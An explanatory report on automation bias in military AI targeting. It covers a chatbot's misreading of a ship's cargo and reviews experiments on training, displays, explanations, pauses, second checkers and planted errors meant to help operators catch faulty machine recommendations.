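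Four people told CNN about the planned operation. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian account. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and stopped. One source said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so the account rests on unnamed sources. It is still not known what the ship was carrying, whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what prompted the closer look. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said which checks the report went through first, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot's reading was wrong.

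Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. The term may fit the analyst, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but it does not fit the readers, who trusted the report as they would a colleague's work. In Lee and See's terms, the readers were judging the wrong process. The format led them to consider an analyst's sources and training, when they needed to ask how well a language model reads a manifest.

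Suppose, with invented figures, that human assessments of cargo are right 95 per cent of the time and a chatbot's are right 70 per cent of the time. If one report in five relies on a chatbot and all the reports look alike, an experienced reader may learn to expect 90 per cent accuracy. That figure is right on average, but the reader will trust every human assessment slightly too little and every chatbot assessment far too much. More experience cannot correct this unless the reader can tell from the report which kind of assessment it contains.

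Labelling every report that involved AI would help only a little, because the label would not distinguish spelling corrections from conclusions about nuclear cargo. The analyst used AI to interpret the evidence and to format the result, and readers needed to know about the interpretation. Officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking information from AI tools. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. According to Novosti, one of CNN's sources said that the error about the ship was not an isolated case of AI error in intelligence work, but no count of such errors is public.

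### What fits into 96 seconds

Someone who knows that a machine produced a recommendation still needs time to check it. If the imaginary officer with 300 recommendations to clear in a shift also spent an hour on breaks and another on handovers, calls and reports, the average time for each recommendation would fall from 96 seconds to 72.

Suppose that 15 of the 300 recommendations are faulty, and that finding a fault takes ten minutes because the officer must obtain a newer image or call someone. If the officer spends ten seconds on each of the other files, they have time for about 31 full checks. If they pick those 31 files at random, they will find one or two of the 15 faults. They would find more if faulty files looked doubtful, but a file with an old and confident classification may look sound.

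An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar calculation for Iran, where a thousand strikes in 24 hours would leave about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that decisions are made one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each target, and staff can check a fixed site weeks before a war. Each target also needs attention from several people, so the figure indicates the tempo of the strikes but is not an estimate of how long anyone spent on the school.

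### Whether approval is control

At the congressional hearing in September 2026, several witnesses disputed the idea that human approval alone shows human control. Anna Mysyshyn said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, Military Times reported. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

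The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car, and Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software detecting a machine gun would not have supplied the evidence Ellison saw in the man's face, and Ellison had the authority to act on it. The case illustrates what human judgment can add, but it is a single success, and soldiers have also misread frightened faces.

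Militaries want speed partly because targets move. A launcher may fire or drive away while an analyst waits for a second image, and an incoming missile leaves even less time. Pentagon planners also wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Admiral Cooper said that AI helped personnel process vast amounts of information quickly while humans made the final decisions. The push for speed also reflects a fear that a slower force will lose to China or another rival. The War on the Rocks article describes this argument as incomplete but not necessarily wrong. Steve Feldstein told the hearing that AI can also help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, so using faster software need not reduce checking.

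These reasons apply much less to a building. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. The missiles in a surprise assault need to arrive together, but staff do not have to check all the targets at once. The school's location had been in American databases for years. A check made weeks earlier may be out of date by the day of the strike, so planners have reason to look again at recent images. That risk does not explain why they would use seven-year-old ones.

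An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to challenge targeting recommendations as well as to produce them, but concedes that questioning the AI's reasoning may take up the time the AI saves. The lost time matters far more for some targets than for others. An army could allow only seconds to decide on an incoming missile and still require a recent image of every fixed building before striking it.

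### Records that would show how operators perform

The dispute over approval continues partly because outsiders cannot see how approvers work. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the hearing that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers. Feldstein asked the Pentagon to collect operational data and review whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets. Counting approvals and strikes would not be enough to judge the operators.

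For each recommendation, an army would need to record what the operator saw, including the dates of the sources, the machine's confidence score and the threshold in force. It would also have to record whether software had interpreted any of the evidence, which sources the operator opened and for how long, what the operator decided, and how many other files were waiting. The army could then distinguish a quick decision after a useful check from an approval without one, and see whether operators checked less as the queue grew.

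To find out whether the decisions were right, a separate team would have to re-examine a random sample of approved targets, rejected targets and places the software never flagged, without knowing the original decisions. If the team found errors in 10 of 200 approvals, the true error rate for approvals would probably lie between about 3 and 9 per cent. Checking only approvals would make an operator who refused every target look faultless, so the sample must include rejected targets. Checking unflagged places could reveal targets that both the software and the operator missed, though if these are rare the sample would have to be very large.

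Some cases would remain undecided because a strike can destroy the evidence of what was there. Armies could keep these logs secret from the public and still let an inspector general or a congressional committee examine them. For Minab, such a log would show whether anyone opened a recent image of the building before approving the strike, which none of the published accounts establishes.

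## Trials of training, displays and procedures

Records of how operators decide can show an army where checking fails, but the army still has to find out how to improve that checking. Besides accountability and stress-exposure training, researchers have tried letting trainees see the machine fail and changing what the screen shows or the order in which people work. A useful remedy makes operators accept less wrong advice without making them reject much more correct advice, and fits within the time they have, but few trials measured all three.

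### Practice with an aid that fails

An instructor can warn trainees that an automated aid makes mistakes, or let them experience some. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey compared these approaches in a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system. All 24 engineering students were told that the aid might fail, but only half received wrong diagnoses during practice. The students who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though not perfectly. They did not check the system more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

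In the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried training with the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. During practice, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of another 24 students, while the other half only heard a warning. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 18 per cent of the students who had practised with missed faults also overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been warned. But when the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of all the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups.

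In Meyer's terms, practice with missed faults taught the students to distrust the aid's silence but did not change their response to its alerts. To make trainees cautious about both, an army would have to show them launchers that the software missed and tractors that it labelled as launchers.

When the aid missed a fault for the second time, only 22 per cent of the students without the special practice overlooked it. They had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. This is a good reason for operators to experience their first such failure in a simulator.

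In a larger experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how long the benefit lasts. All 88 students knew that the aid was imperfect and that they should verify its diagnoses. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 who had received one earlier followed it, compared with nine of the other 44.

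The benefit of seeing an early failure may fade as the aid keeps working. After five right diagnoses in a row, none of the 22 students who had seen an early failure followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 who had not. After 20 right diagnoses, about two hours into the session, two students in the first group and three in the second did. These numbers are too small to establish that the effect wore off, and students who had seen an early failure opened slightly more of the relevant readings throughout. But the benefit could still fade over months of work with a reliable system.

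More checking would not have prevented every error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Four of those five had apparently looked at the readings without taking them in, so anyone judging by a log of opened files would mistake them for careful operators.

This training seems to add little burden. Students who had seen an early failure did not take significantly longer to check diagnoses, although their trust fell sharply and never reached the other group's level. Lower trust did little harm in the simulator because students could use the readings to determine whether a diagnosis was right. An analyst who distrusts the AI but has no such check might reject more good advice.

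Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, describe people who met misleading recommendations early in a simulated shift and kept overriding the tool after it had improved. This is weak evidence that the early failures caused the later overriding, because all the participants saw the same alerts in the same order and none were randomly assigned to an early failure. People who noticed the first mistakes may have been more sceptical to begin with.

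Training can substantially reduce some errors caused by automation bias, although the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues taught students about automation bias and the errors it causes. The students then followed fewer wrong directives from an automated aid, but they still overlooked as many problems that the aid did not announce.

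### Displays that show when to doubt the aid

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 80 per cent of the time cannot tell which recommendations to doubt. Suppose half of all cases occur in clear weather, where the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and half in haze, where it is right 65 per cent of the time. The operator alone is right 75 per cent of the time in both. An operator who does not know which cases are hazy does best to follow the aid every time, and is right in 80 per cent of cases. If the display shows when the aid's confidence is low, the operator can follow the aid in clear weather and ignore it in haze, and be right in 85 per cent of cases.

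McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), tested two ways of informing pilots about the reliability of an aid that helped them deal with ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Thirty instructor pilots flew a series of approaches in a simulator. Half learned only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

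Nadine Sarter had earlier used the same problem to compare a *status* display, which showed pilots where the ice was, with a *command* display, which gave instructions for dealing with it. Nine pilots used each display, and another nine flew without an aid. Both displays helped when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without an aid, and the harm was greater with the command display. Sarter recommended status displays for dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This advice is consistent with the experiments on degree of automation.

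The usefulness of a confidence display depends on the accuracy of its confidence scores. If the display in the weather example reversed the two conditions, the operator would ignore the aid when it was right 95 per cent of the time and follow it when it was right 65 per cent of the time. The operator would then be right in only 70 per cent of cases, which is worse than if they ignored the aid altogether.

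Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, gave 28 participants misleading scores of this kind in an F-16 simulator. The participants, half of them pilots with military backgrounds, directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet combined the aircraft's sensor data into a score for each of five suspected targets, and participants were supposed to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score by opening each aircraft's readings. After each decision, they learned whether the target was real or a decoy.

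Each participant flew four missions. In one, all five scores were right, and in another, all five were wrong. In a third, the first three were right and the last two were wrong, and in the fourth, the first three were wrong and the last two were right. Participants' trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 in the two missions that began with right scores and 2.4 in the two that began with wrong ones. Trust did not differ significantly between the mission where all five scores were right and the one where only the last two were wrong.

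Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. If so, operators could keep trusting software after conditions change, even when they learn the truth about every target. But the comparison used averages for whole missions, and most scores in the deteriorating mission were right, so its average could hide a late fall in trust. The experiment varied only the accuracy of the scores and the amount of other work, so it shows how a display might mislead pilots but not how to protect them.

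Another approach is to help pilots divide their attention between watching an autonomous agent and doing their other tasks. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a new system designed to do this. Participants did combat-related tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while an agent appeared to control the aircraft. With the system, they performed better, reported a lower workload and trusted the agent more.

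Lower workload is a benefit, but higher trust is a benefit only if the agent is reliable enough to warrant it. A pilot who stopped watching the agent might also do better on other tasks, feel less burdened and report more trust. To test oversight, a trial would need to compare how many of the agent's failures pilots catch with and without the system.

### When explanations help

Explanations can help operators check an AI's advice or merely give them a reason to agree with it, and on average they make little difference to accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks ("XAI" means explainable AI). People given AI advice with an explanation did about half a standard deviation better than people with no help, but only 0.09 of a standard deviation better than people given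 the advice alone. With a gain of 0.09, the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54 per cent of people given only the advice, where 50 per cent would mean no benefit.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The studies with the highest risk of bias reported the largest benefits, and without them the gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no reliable difference, whether it listed the features behind a prediction, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the answer.

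A small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this among 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced the harm done by wrong advice, but they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and changed whom people held responsible, which worked against that benefit.

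Expertise may determine which effect is stronger. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) asked 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge to help decide which internet domains to block. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI less, apparently because they had their own criteria and the explanations exposed doubtful cases. They performed no better and did not find the task more demanding. An explanation that reassures a novice may therefore make an expert more wary without helping either find errors.

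Explanations seem most useful when they make an answer quicker to check. In experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, where the AI's answer took a lot of work to check unaided, people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking easier. In easy mazes, they could check the answer without an explanation.

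Joseph Mercado and colleagues found a similar result in a 2016 experiment on military planning. Software recommended one of two plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and 30 people chose between the plans. When the display also showed the software's reasoning, the likely outcome and the uncertainties, people were better at both accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. The display gave them facts about the vehicles and the mission that they could compare with their orders.

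In the launcher example, a note that the vehicle's length contributed 40 per cent to the score would give an officer little to check, whereas a note that the newest image is seven years old would give them an obvious reason to look for another. But a display can only warn of an old image if the software has its correct date.

Language models create a further problem because they can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people often take a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer, despite evidence that the text does not faithfully represent the underlying computation. An analyst who finds no flaw in the reasoning therefore still has to check the answer against source material, such as the manifest or the photograph.

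People in Malamas and Koutras's simulated operations centre accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive than when it was cautious, and some cited the tool's tone as a reason. They also moved towards automatic acceptance sooner when the tool issued many high-confidence alerts in a row. Malamas and Koutras do not say how many people took part or report any statistical tests, and not all the participants were professional analysts. If the effect is real, designers could reduce unwarranted acceptance with little effort by using assertive language only for well-supported recommendations.

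None of this shows that explanations help military personnel catch mistakes. Nor does the research reported by Schneier on Security, which found reduced algorithm aversion among Israeli personnel.

Explanations also take time to read. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations draw analysts' attention away from the original signal, which shifts mental work without removing it. Professionals also ask whether a decision would survive an audit, according to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, so an explanation may be useful to them as a defence even if it doesn't reveal an error. Cau (2025) notes that experiments on AI advice rarely measure mental load, so it is unknown how much explanations usually add.

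### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who forms an opinion before seeing a machine's advice cannot simply adopt the machine's opinion. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 online volunteers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some volunteers saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

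Taken together, these three obstacles reduced but did not eliminate the acceptance of wrong advice. They helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Volunteers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an army that chose its software by user ratings might reject the safest version.

Recording a first judgment can also make people reject correct advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They may have been defending a position they had already taken, as people did in the research on accountability. Recording an opinion first did not lengthen the task.

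Having operators judge before they see the machine's advice does not guarantee independence either. Volunteers in Holbrook's drone study judged first, but still changed their answer to match the robot's in more than half of the cases where the two disagreed. Participants in Rieger and Manzey's luggage-search study coped better with time pressure when the advice came after their inspection, but mostly still did worse than the aid alone. The procedure makes most sense when operators have information that the machine lacks. Otherwise, it may only encourage them to overrule a machine that is more accurate than they are.

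Operators often do not have time for forced pauses. A 30-second pause on each of 300 nominations would take two and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. Operators could recover much of that time if they could study the image during the pause. An army could also limit the pauses to fixed buildings. In *The Mirage of Safety*, Abouzahra (2026) proposes a similar "strategic friction" for security software and plans experiments to test the ideas behind it.

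### A second person

Requiring two people to approve each strike may not be safer than relying on one. In the same 2000 study that tested training, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many errors of both omission and commission as people working alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

Two people checking an automated system may do no better than one careful person, because each may leave the checking to the other. In a 2018 experiment, Dietlind Cymek found that people who shared responsibility for monitoring an automated system checked it less than people who had sole responsibility.

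Another reason is that two people often look at the same evidence. Suppose 50 of 100 faulty nominations have a mistake visible in the file, and the other 50 look sound unless someone opens a newer image. An officer who reads only the file and notices 80 per cent of visible mistakes will catch 40. A second officer who independently reads the same file equally well will catch eight more. If the second officer also opens the newer images and reads them equally well, the pair will catch 88.

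The second officer should therefore use a different source and decide before seeing the first officer's answer. Otherwise the second officer may take a colleague's approval as evidence that someone has checked, as officials did when they mistook the chatbot's conclusion about a Chinese ship for an analyst's work. A proper second check roughly doubles the staff time, or more than doubles it if the newer image takes ten minutes to obtain. It is therefore better suited to fixed targets than to incoming missiles.

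### Planting errors for operators to find

Airports have partly solved the problem of rare threats. Software inserts a fictitious gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real threats seldom provide. Managers also get a record of how many of the inserted threats each screener detects.

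The trial with 125 new American screeners supports part of this reasoning, because they did better with rare threats after a block of frequent ones with feedback. But every screener went through the same sequence, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The screeners also became more willing to report a threat, which delays more passengers with harmless bags.

A targeting cell could plant faulty recommendations in the same way. If 15 of an officer's 300 recommendations were already faulty, 15 planted ones would raise the total to 30 in 315. The odds that a recommendation is sound would fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, so an officer who adjusted ideally would need only half as much evidence before rejecting one. The officer would catch more real mistakes but also reject more sound recommendations. Feedback on the planted cases could improve the officer's ability to tell faulty recommendations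 from sound ones, if the planted faults resembled real ones.

The life-support experiments suggest that people learn about the particular failures they see, so planting mislabelled tractors would probably not teach anyone to look for out-of-date images. Planted cases also carry a risk that airports do not face, because a fictitious target could reach a weapon. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the method in a live military targeting queue.

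### Arguing against the recommendation

The largest reported gain comes from a dissertation on military cyber-intelligence. It describes an experiment with 156 participants that varied several conditions at once (a factorial design). Participants worked on one of three kinds of intelligence (intercepted signals, imagery or public information) at two levels of ambiguity. A control group received no special help. The others had to question the AI's conclusion as an opponent would, generate alternative scenarios, or use an aid for reasoning about probabilities.

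Adversarial questioning worked best. It raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and by more when the evidence was ambiguous. The reported effect was 1.3 standard deviations, over 14 times the average effect Haag found for explanations. An effect that large means the average person who used the method would do better than about 90 per cent of those who did not.

An effect this large from a single dissertation needs independent replication before an army relies on it. Overall accuracy also does not show whether people accepted wrong advice less often, rejected correct advice less often, or both. The method is plausible because, like the TADMUS display, it brings contrary evidence to people's attention. It would probably take longer than accepting a recommendation, and it cannot reveal a faulty recommendation if nobody has access to the evidence against that recommendation.

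The table compares the remedies. Its last column marks those that no listed study tested on serving military personnel or under time pressure.

| Remedy | Evidence | Participants | Known cost | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with an aid's failures | Bahner and colleagues; Reichenbach and colleagues | Two groups of 24 engineering students, and 88 more | Lower trust, but no significant increase in checking time | Serving personnel; time pressure |
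| Status display instead of commands | Sarter | 27 pilots | Wrong information still does harm | Serving personnel |
| Changing confidence scores | McGuirl and Sarter | 30 instructor pilots | Wrong scores could mislead | Serving personnel |
| Guidance on where to look | Smith and Schnell | People flying with an autonomous agent | Trust rises, perhaps too far; workload falls | Unclear whether serving personnel took part |
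| Explanations | Haag; Roch and colleagues | 7,706 in the comparison with advice alone; 139 with security knowledge | Attention to the explanation; possible unwarranted trust or distrust | Error detection by serving personnel; time pressure as a separate factor |
| Wording matched to confidence | Malamas and Koutras | Number not reported; not all professional analysts | Not measured | The remedy itself |
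| Own judgment first | Buçinca and colleagues; Fogliato and colleagues; Rieger and Manzey | 199 volunteers; 19 veterinary radiologists; people searching luggage images | More right advice rejected | Serving personnel |
| Forced pause | Buçinca and colleagues | The same 199 volunteers | 30 seconds a case | Serving personnel; time pressure |
| Second person | Skitka and colleagues; Cymek | People in simulated monitoring tasks | About twice the staff time; each person may check less | Serving personnel; time pressure |
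| Planted threats | Wolfe and colleagues | 125 new airport screeners | More false alarms; extra images to examine | Serving military personnel; time pressure |
| Adversarial questioning | A dissertation | 156 people | Time per case not established | Unclear whether serving personnel took part; time pressure |
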